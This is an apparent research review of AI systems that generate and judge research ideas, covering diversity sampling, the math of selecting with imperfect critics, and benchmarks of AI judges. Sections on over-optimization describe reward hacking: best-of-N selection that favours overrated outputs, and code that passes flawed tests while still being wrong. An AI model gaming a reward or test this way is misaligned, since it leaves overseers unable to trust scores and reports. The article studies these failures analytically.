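| Random sets | 250.4 | 8.0% | 3.75 |
| Alien sampler | 225.2 | 51.3% | 4.03 |

The sampler covered four times as many distinct ideas as Claude did in separate calls, but letting Claude see its earlier choices closed most of that gap. The evidence on quality is thin. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each read one idea per method, and they rated even random sets above Gemini's, perhaps because Claude can write a respectable proposal around almost any three atoms. A GPT-5.5 judge preferred the alien ideas in 55.6% of comparisons, but it was told to favour plausible ideas that don't follow a familiar recipe, which is close to what the sampler optimizes.

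An automated research system then ran preliminary experiments on ten ideas from each method, and the GPT-5.5 judge ranked the reports on alien ideas highest on average. Claude's projects drifted towards interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Two of its ten initial ideas involved interpretability, but eight of its ten final reports did, compared with none of the reports on alien ideas. Widening the initial search may achieve little if later stages pull ideas back to familiar topics.

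In one test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025. They ranked 1,143,135 sets and checked whether the top 10,000 included combinations that appeared in 2025 papers. With β at zero, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations, 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of these were strictly new, meaning no earlier paper had contained all three atoms. With β at 0.4, the list contained 40 strictly new combinations, about three times the chance level. At 0.6 there were 16, not far above the 12 expected by chance, and at 0.9 there were none.

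A moderate push away from what researchers would think of therefore helps, but a strong one doesn't. The decline could occur because the most alien ideas are bad, or because they are good but nobody will reach them for years. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts a combination as a success only if some researcher thought of it within a year.

The sampler also can't propose an atom that no paper contains, so it is capable only of what Boden calls combinational creativity. Its coherence model is a learned critic whose standards come from published work. Publications leave out failed attempts, so a combination may look neglected when several people have tried it and given up. Weiss and another of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and develops commercial tools for research discovery.

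### Other ways to widen the search

Pairing random concepts, as in Gwern's day-dreaming loop, is simpler. When Goedecke built a version, the models produced vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might propose a touch screen that exploits the networked nature of fungi, without describing what that would look like. Restricting the concepts to mechanisms and supplying a specific problem helped. So did choosing a problem he knew well, because he could then tell which ideas were good. Asking for a random fact kept producing the same few facts, so he had to request twenty at a time about one discipline after another. The prototype produced a few ideas that he found new and promising.

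A designer can also vary the starting point of each run. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The embeddings spread out considerably, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the number of distinct answers levelled off more slowly when the model reasoned in a randomly chosen language each time. People can supply research directions as seeds, though Artiles and colleagues point out that these usually come from areas the community already finds easy to think about.

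Other methods try to sample from the tail, the many answers that each have a low probability. Raising the temperature is a crude way to do this and can produce nonsense before it produces rare ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* has the model write several answers along with their probabilities, or only answers below a stated probability. In creative writing, this raised measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a list, without probabilities, can provide much of this benefit. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems.

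The probabilities the model writes are its own estimates and may not match how often it would produce each answer. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, so it mainly reverses the effects of post-training and doesn't reach ideas the base model would hardly ever produce. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used can't fix the loss of diversity on their own, but they tested turning off the model's visible reasoning, not this method.

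Quality-diversity search sorts candidates into kinds, keeps the best of each kind, and varies the survivors to produce new candidates. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) mentions it as a way for reinforcement learning to build a repertoire of distinct behaviours. In an idea pipeline, an unusual proposal would only have to beat others of its own kind, so a critic that favours conventional ideas could eliminate fewer unusual ones. But someone has to define the kinds, and the search does not protect an idea that differs in a way nobody anticipated. A similar principle can guide training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps good but rare answers in the preference data.

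### When one model both generates and judges

A model that both generates and critiques ideas may be able to appreciate an idea it would never have. For example, Razin and colleagues trained a route-finding model that could recognize routes it never managed to produce. Similarly, the critic might strongly prefer an idea that the generator had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, if something else, such as a random pairing, supplied it.

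Generating and critiquing draw on the same knowledge, however. If the training text wrongly describes a method as a dead end, the model will rarely propose that method and will probably mark it down when it comes from elsewhere. The critic may also favour familiar writing. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that language model judges prefer text resembling their own output. Such a critic would mark down the few rare ideas that the model does generate, because they are unlike what it usually writes.

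A critic from another developer may be less independent than it seems. Working separately, Claude and Gemini had about 5% of their distinct three-atom sets in common, whereas two random selections of 300 from more than three million sets would almost never share even one. This is overlap in what the models propose, and their errors of judgement could overlap more or less. A developer could test this by giving both critics good ideas that neither model generates and checking whether they reject the same ones.

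## What selection by an imperfect critic can achieve

A critic that is often wrong can still do much better than picking ideas at random. The size of the improvement depends on how closely its scores track the ideas' real value and on what kind of mistakes it makes. A simple statistical model quantifies both effects.

### Picking the top-scored idea

Suppose every idea has a true value and a score, and that across everything the generator might propose, the two follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Their correlation is r, which is 0 if the scores carry no information about value and 1 if they rank ideas perfectly. With both measured in standard deviations from the average,

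true value = r × score + error,

where the error averages zero at every score. Picking the highest score raises only the first term. So, for the top-scored of N independently generated ideas,

expected true value = r × the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

That maximum has no exact formula, but Gwern's web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. The maximum is about 2.51 for N = 100, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 3.85 for N = 10,000, so each tenfold increase in the batch adds less than the one before.

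Nobody can observe r directly, but a developer can measure how often a critic picks the better of two ideas. For pairs drawn at random,

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The critic ranks a pair correctly when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in value. These two differences also have correlation r. They behave like two directions separated by an angle of arccos(r), so their signs disagree in a fraction arccos(r)/π of cases.

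TASTE tests the ability to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, and humans matched them an estimated 77% of the time. The table converts both figures into gains, measured in standard deviations of true value, and adds a perfect critic for comparison.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Expected gain, best of 100 | Expected gain, best of 1,000 |
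|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

In this model, improving the critic helps far more than enlarging the batch. The 60% critic would need about a billion ideas to match what the 77% critic gets from 100. When it chooses from 1,000 ideas, its pick is worse than the average idea about one time in seven. Even a good critic will usually miss the best idea. In Gwern's simulations, a critic needs a correlation of about 0.91 to have an even chance of picking the best of 100.

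The conversion from accuracy to r works only for random pairs. If a test includes only pairs with a clear winner, the task is easier and the formula overstates r. For example, the critic with an r of 0.31 would be right about 68% of the time on pairs whose true values lie two standard deviations apart, and the formula would turn that into an r of about 0.53. Also, when the labels come from experts, r measures correlation with expert opinion, which may differ from an idea's real worth.

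A standard deviation here is the spread of the generator's own ideas, so an improvement of two standard deviations may be small if the generator keeps proposing variations on one theme.

### A penalty for being unfamiliar

So far the critic's errors have been random. Suppose it also marks unfamiliar ideas down by one standard deviation of its scores, perhaps because of typicality bias in the ratings it learned from. An ordinary idea must score 2.33 standard deviations above the mean to get into the top 1%. An unfamiliar idea must score 3.33 before the penalty, which cuts its chance of passing from 1% to about 0.04%. This assumes that unfamiliar ideas would otherwise score like ordinary ones and are too rare to move the cut-off. If they make up a tenth of the batch, they make up only about 0.5% of the survivors.

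The same penalty reduces an unfamiliar idea's chances less when the critic keeps more of the batch. If the critic keeps the top half, the penalty lowers an unfamiliar idea's chance of being kept from 50% to 16%. So when a pipeline generates more ideas but keeps the same number, the penalty reduces unfamiliar ideas' chances more, even though the critic hasn't changed.

An idea can overcome the penalty by being better, but a weak critic's scores rise only slightly with true value. Raising an idea's expected score by one standard deviation takes an increase of 1/r standard deviations in its true value. That is 1.3 standard deviations for the 77% critic and 3.2 for the 60% critic. An increase of 3.2 is about the difference between an average idea and the best of a thousand.

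An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect any of this. If unfamiliar ideas make up a tenth of the pool, the penalty would lower the 60% critic's accuracy on random pairs by less than half a percentage point. To find the penalty, a developer has to directly compare familiar and unfamiliar ideas of similar quality.

### When good ideas are rare

The normal model suits a field where ideas range smoothly from poor to excellent, but in some fields nearly every idea fails. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and the critic passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, it passes 80 of the 100 good ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones, so only about 1.6% of the survivors are good.

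Generating more ideas doesn't help, because the good and bad ideas that get past the critic increase together. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about a model that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, resampling doesn't lower the share of passing programs that are wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

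A second critic can help a lot, but only if its mistakes differ from the first's. The table shows the results of applying two critics to the same 100,000 ideas and keeping those that both pass.

| Critics | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Two, independent errors | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| Two, error correlation of 0.42 | 71 | 2,243 | 3% |
| Two, identical errors | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

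The 0.42 correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured how often leading AI judges from different companies err on the same pairs of chatbot answers. Applying it to good and bad research ideas alike is an assumption, but doing so shows how quickly the benefit disappears. Two Gemini models had a similar correlation of 0.40, so using a critic from another company made no difference there. The leading judges were more accurate than weaker open models but shared more of their remaining errors. Errors overlapped less between a leading judge and an open model than between two judges from either group.

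Other tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

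That last gap matters for unusual ideas. Often a judge on the panel recognizes the right answer but is outvoted. Disagreement among the judges can help a developer find such cases, but as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, it can't expose an error that every judge shares.

Shared errors also bias the scores a critic gives a generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. It also reports that they underrate more accurate models. A critic can therefore mark down correct answers from a generator that is more accurate than it is.

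### When stricter selection backfires

Picking the highest score favors ideas that are overrated as well as ideas that are good. The page *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option picked is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

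In the normal model, this disappointment is harmless to the choice itself. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so a larger batch always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that real critics can do worse. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller critics on its choices, and had each critic pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimization, or reward hacking. The curve followed

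R = d × (α − βd),

where R is the gain in the large model's score, α and β are constants for a given critic, and d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n for the best of n answers. The gain peaks when d reaches α/2β. Critics trained on more comparisons reached higher scores and suffered less from over-optimization. Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal errors can't produce a decline, so the critics' errors must have had some other shape.

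Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which shapes are dangerous. Let Q(u) be the average true value of ideas at score percentile u, written as a fraction. The expected value of the top-scored of N ideas is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N × u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. A critic can therefore rank most ideas well and still select poorly if it misranks the ideas it scores highest. V can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, usually near the top of the score range.

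An extremely high score could come from an extremely good idea or an extremely large error, and whether the gains from selection level off depends on which is more likely. Gui and colleagues assume that an idea's true value has an upper limit. Under this assumption, if errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that selection keeps helping. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has more large ones, the gains level off. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are fairly common, an extreme score eventually carries no information and the selected idea is no better than average.

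Selection can even be worse than random if the critic's errors are largest for the worst ideas. In one simulation of this kind, results got worse as batches grew, although the critic's ranking accuracy was 83%. Vague, ambitious research proposals might fit this pattern, since they are hard to score and may seldom work.

In practice, such failures seem to be uncommon but severe. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One critic did best when choosing between two programs, and picked a correct program 5.9 percentage points less often when choosing among 32. Three others did worse with every increase in batch size, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures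 about as well as a special measure of the top scores did. But a test with 32 answers per question provides almost no information about the top 0.1% of scores, so a critic that passes it could still fail when picking from 1,000 ideas.

Training on more comparisons helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

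√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K measures how strongly the pipeline selects. For the best of N, K is about log N − 1. Once K passes log M, further selection has nothing left to work with. The rule fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per question. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A better critic may be worth a billion extra ideas, but it isn't cheap to get one just by collecting more of the same data.

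Several remedies make selection more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of best-of-N that leaves the reward model unchanged, and cites earlier work in which combining several critics reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps the chosen outputs close to what the generator usually writes, on the grounds that unlikely outputs are more prone to reward hacking. This is sensible for a chatbot, but in a search for new ideas it adds the familiarity penalty described above by design. A high score is weaker evidence for a very unusual proposal than for an ordinary one, but a pipeline that always discounts unusual proposals for this reason will return ordinary ones.

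### Passing ideas the critic has never seen

A weak critic can still be useful on unfamiliar ideas if they share general features with the ideas it learned from. Aouad and colleagues prove that a critic can't tell good answers from bad outside its training comparisons if each answer's value is independent of every other's. Comparisons between some answers then give no information about the rest, so the best estimate for each of the rest is the overall average. In the experiments, however, critics trained on 1,000 prompts made useful choices among answers to 128 new ones, so they had learned something general. This was a mild test, because the new answers came from the same generator and the same kind of prompt. For research proposals, the general features might include whether an experiment has a control group, or whether its result could count against the hypothesis.

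A critic can also help by rejecting errors, without assessing what makes the remaining ideas good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfamiliar ideas are good, and a critic that checks only for known mistakes rejects 90% of the bad ideas and one of the good ones. Of the 108 ideas left, 9 are good, which raises the share of good ideas from 1% to about 8%. Such a critic can catch a familiar algebra mistake in a new kind of proof, but it can't catch a new kind of mistake.

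If the pipeline can test ideas, the critic doesn't have to find the best one. When the 60% critic ranks 10,000 ideas, its top pick has an expected value 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers instead test its top 100 and keep the best result, they can expect about 3.2, provided the tests measure true value accurately. A perfect critic would give 3.85 without any tests. Testing 100 ideas chosen at random would give 2.5, so most of the gain comes from testing, and the critic adds the rest by supplying a better list.

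Researchers can also reserve some of those 100 trials for ideas with low scores. Suppose the 60% critic has the familiarity penalty, and a tenth of the 10,000 ideas are unfamiliar but as good on average as the rest. The 100 highest-scoring ideas will include an unfamiliar one only about 40% of the time. Using ten of the trials for ideas drawn at random from the remaining ideas adds about one unfamiliar idea and lowers the average value of the ideas tried from 0.81 to 0.74 standard deviations.

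A quota works better if unfamiliar ideas are ranked only against each other. Giving the ten places to the highest-scored unfamiliar ideas doesn't lower the average value, because a penalty that applies equally to all of them leaves their order unchanged. Somebody has to identify the unfamiliar ideas, but that is easier than judging them. One way is to use the availability score that Artiles and colleagues computed from authors' past papers. If unfamiliar ideas are worse on average, though, their low scores are partly justified and the quota wastes trials.

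Testing randomly chosen rejects is a poor way to find very rare good ideas. In the example with one good idea per 1,000, the critic rejects 20 good ideas along with 94,905 bad ones. Testing an idea the critic accepted is about 75 times as likely to find a good one as testing a reject, and testing 100 random rejects would have only a 2% chance of finding any. Where good ideas are more common, a random sample of rejects can show how good the rejects are on average and provide results for retraining the critic.

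A milder form of random acceptance, called soft best-of-N, favours high scores without always taking the highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. Moderate randomness did modestly better than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a rank-based version raised the share of correct answers by 0.7 percentage points on average, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations where the critic's top scores were misleading.

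## How well AI critics judge research ideas

How much a critic helps depends on how often it picks the better of two ideas and whether it marks down unfamiliar ones. Several groups have measured how often AI critics pick the better idea, and their results range from no better than chance to more than 80%. The results vary this much partly because the tests define "better" differently. An idea can count as better because an expert prefers it, other researchers cite it, reviewers call it novel, or it works.

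### What safety researchers prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers will prefer. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked backwards to a question that might have led to it, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks still fail against new attacks. After adding some questions of their own, the team kept 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals to address them.

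Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised scores given with strong confidence. For every other combination of confidence and stage, it was between 42% and 59%.

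Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed so often. In 17% of disagreements one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can fix both problems. But another 23% were about facts that nobody had yet established but an experiment could, such as how well a technique would generalize. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, which an experiment couldn't resolve.

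For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. In each of the resulting 92 pairs, that researcher's preference was the right answer. To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. The scores matched the answers 77% of the time, or 83% in the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals.

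Of the nineteen models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the weakest scored about 41%. The test had so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and only Fable 5's score was above chance by more than that margin, and only just. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models at other tasks.

Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Many models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals, and swapping them changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models most affected by order tended to be the least accurate, even though the final scores averaged over both orders.

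Models also gave too much weight to the question behind each proposal. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' written justifications still relied on this criterion 42% of the time when two proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. A critic that judges this way would tend to reject a proposal that replaces the question with a better one.

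These scores are limited evidence of how well researchers and models can judge proposals. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning. Either might choose differently with a day to read the literature. The models also had no equivalent of the discussions. Without discussion, the researchers were close to chance too, so the 77% applies only to people who had talked a proposal over with a colleague.

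A more basic objection is that the benchmark's answers are the researchers' preferences. Nobody knows which proposals would have produced useful results, so a model that predicted results better than the researchers would still lose a point whenever it disagreed with them.

An AI critic had also already filtered the proposals. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidates for each question, and graders running on the same model discarded most of them over several rounds before the researchers scored any. If newer models share those graders' standards, the filtering had already removed many of the differences between proposals that they could have detected. The 60% may therefore reflect how well a second critic ranks proposals that a similar critic has already accepted, and accuracy could be higher on an unfiltered batch.

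### One researcher's taste

No single critic can match the preferences of researchers who want different things. In *TASTE*, some but not all models did better when the prompt included examples of the researchers' other choices. The models' justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to model individual taste directly. Their system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. A general model turns the ratings into a preference, and a personal model adjusts the weights and adds rules for one researcher. To train the general part, they used a "teacher" model that saw what happened after a proposal, such as later papers and citations, and used this to improve the written rubrics and rules.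 The system that made the predictions saw only information available at the time of the proposal.

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. A prediction counted as correct only if the system made it with the two options shown in either order, and confident choices counted for more. The general model scored 0.680 and the personal models 0.693, a difference of about one of the 70 test choices. A language model given a researcher's 15 choices in its prompt scored 0.479.

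So the general model accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, and 15 choices added little on average. But the differences between people were real. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the full personal models predicted more of these conflicts than models that only adjusted the weights. An averaged critic would probably discard an idea that divides opinion, so a pipeline could instead run several personal critics and keep any idea that one of them rates very highly.

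### What other researchers cite

Citations supply far more training data than ten researchers can. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The team trained a critic, Scientific Judge, to read the two titles and abstracts, reason in writing, and pick the more cited paper. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

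The table shows results for the best version, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). A pair counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25%, so the figures aren't comparable with those from *TASTE*.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
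| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Tong and colleagues found that training raised the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points both on 541 pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on 245 pairs on very similar topics. This suggests the judge wasn't simply recognizing famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. However, part of its ability seems to come from general training on text, since GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024 without special training on citations.

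How well the judge performed on fields outside its training depended on its base model. A version trained only on computer science scored 70.9% on physics, compared with 64.4% for the untrained model and 81.2% for the version trained on every field. When Tong and colleagues repeated this with a different 32-billion-parameter model, the computer science version scored 79.1% on physics and the all-fields version scored 79.4%.

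This is good evidence about the second meaning of "cannot recognize", that an idea lies outside the examples from which the critic learned its standards. Papers from 2025 were outside those examples, and so were physics papers for a judge that had learned only from computer science papers. The standards still carried over, so a critic isn't limited to the ideas it learned from.

The judge's average accuracy doesn't show that it can recognize a new kind of idea. Most papers published in 2025 extend work from 2024, so the few that don't have little effect on the average. If one pair in 20 depended on recognizing an unfamiliar idea, the judge could get all of those pairs wrong and still score 83.1% overall by getting 87.5% of the rest right.

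Citations are also a poor guide to the value of papers that open new topics, because these have fewer potential readers who will cite them than papers on crowded topics do, at least until others follow. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Their judge would have learned to rank such papers low, and retraining it a few years later would correct the error only after the community had changed its mind. In one example, the judge's reasoning refers to a paper's relevance, the dynamics of its field and its "citation momentum". These are reasonable predictors of popularity, but they have little to do with whether a claim is true. Tong and colleagues went on to use the judge to train a generator, which builds the same preference into the ideas the generator proposes.

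The judge also had information that a pipeline's critic lacks, because an abstract usually reports how the work turned out. TastyBench, a smaller 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues mention, suggests that this matters. It ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations. Models predicted the order poorly when given only each paper's core idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when given the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

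### Whether an idea is new

Many pipelines also use a critic to judge how novel an idea is, as Gwern's day-dreaming loop does. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models on this task. They took their novel ideas from papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had ratings in the top tenth of its area, and most of its reviewers had praised its originality while none had disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth whose reviewers had disputed their originality, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote each idea in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area. Opus 4.6 removed experimental results from the human-written abstracts so that the judges would see only the ideas.

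Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the judge's verdicts. Two prompts asked which of two ideas was novel, but only one mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. On pairs that included a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict 55.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points to below 50%, with ties counted as wrong.

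Testing the judges on human papers wouldn't have revealed the problem. On those papers, GPT-5.4 dropped only about 7 points after the same switch, while Opus 4.6 dropped about 21. A developer choosing the steadier judge from these results would have picked GPT-5.4, which failed on generated ideas.

The accuracy figures assume that Sonnet 4.5's quick ideas were less novel than highly rated papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time. The finding that verdicts are unstable doesn't depend on that assumption, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. But because the test counts every generated idea as less novel, it can't show whether a judge would notice if a generated idea were original.

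Giving the judge related papers to read raised accuracy by at most 16 points and didn't help some models at all. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which the judge went from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the papers. In one, it had initially judged an idea combining two concepts to be novel, as the reviewers had. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". By that standard, nothing produced by what Boden calls combinational creativity could be new. In another case, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known parts, then reversed its judgment because none of the papers it received contained the whole combination.

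More elaborate judges did no better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much. Two systems designed to check novelty did worse than the cheapest simple prompt.

Scoring one idea at a time on a fixed scale is even harder. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench from 1,381 papers submitted to the same conference in 2022 and 2023. They combined the reviewers' ratings of each paper into a score from 1 (nothing new) to 5 (highly innovative). Models read a summary of each idea and the abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gave their own score.

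The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a model's F1 over the five possible scores and is given here out of 100. F1 combines the share of ideas with a given score that the model identifies and the share of its guesses of that score that are right. GPT-5 did best of seven models, with 17.2, but picking scores at random would get about 18, given how many ideas have each score. The best models missed the true score by 0.93 on average, while always answering 3 would miss it by 0.86. None of the seven correctly gave any idea a score of 1.

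The reviewers had read whole papers and the models had only summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But the models consistently made the mistake of giving mostly 3s and 4s, even though their written arguments covered most of the points the reviewers had made. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same preference for middling scores in newer models, with Gemini 3 Pro a partial exception. It suggests that a model's internal state contains a better judgement than the score it gives.

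To extract that judgement, they let a model reason about an idea and then recorded its hidden state, the numbers from which it computes its next token. A simple classifier, trained on ideas that reviewers had scored, predicted the novelty score from those numbers. The program then inserted the prediction into the model's text, and the model wrote a justification to match. Across nine open models, macro-F1 rose to between 20 and 25, on average 22.3% above the best alternative for each model. The classifier also identified some of the least novel ideas, though not with any of the three Qwen models.

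That is an improvement, but only to slightly better than random guessing. The evidence for a hidden judgement is also weaker than it looks. If models form this judgement by reasoning, the classifier should do much better at the end of the reasoning than at the start. It did for several of the nine models, but for two it was slightly better on the first token.

A pipeline that only ranks ideas doesn't need accurate scores, as long as better ideas score higher. But critics' tendency to give middling scores is a problem when the pipeline has to pick a few ideas from thousands. If a critic gives a highly original idea the same score of 4 as hundreds of ordinary ones, the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether that idea is selected.

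### Whether an idea will work

Researchers most want to know whether a method will work, and preferences, citations and novelty are all substitutes for that. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) addresses the question more directly. According to Schopf and Färber, its benchmark requires a model to predict which of two research ideas performs better on a given set of tests. The correct answer comes from an experiment, so a critic can be right when most experts are wrong.

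Models do much better when they can see results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used that result to design the next one. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed for its experiments to match a human expert's score. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

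Its predecessor, Opus 5, was near chance on *TASTE*. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, since a model that can run experiments can recover from a bad guess, while a critic that reads a proposal once can't. The tests also differ in that *TasteVal* supplies the problem and scores progress on it, while *TASTE* tests whether a model can predict which problem and plan people would prefer. Good results on *TasteVal* therefore don't show that a model can choose what to work on.

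Evidence from political science suggests that choosing a research question is harder for AI models than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions fairly well but were far from their concrete approaches. Although this looks like the opposite of the previous finding, the two are compatible, because a direction can be popular without being the best one, and a good approach can go unpublished. Like the test that Artiles and colleagues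 ran on their alien sampler, *IdeaTaste* gives no credit for good ideas that researchers missed.

### A test for unfamiliar good ideas

None of these benchmarks measures how unfamiliarity affects a critic's judgement of a good idea. A test of this would need ideas whose worth is known because they have been tried, and a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the critic. The availability score that Artiles and colleagues computed from authors' past papers could serve as that measure. The better idea would need to be the unfamiliar one in half of the pairs and the familiar one in the other half. Otherwise a critic could do well just by favouring unfamiliar ideas, or familiar ones.

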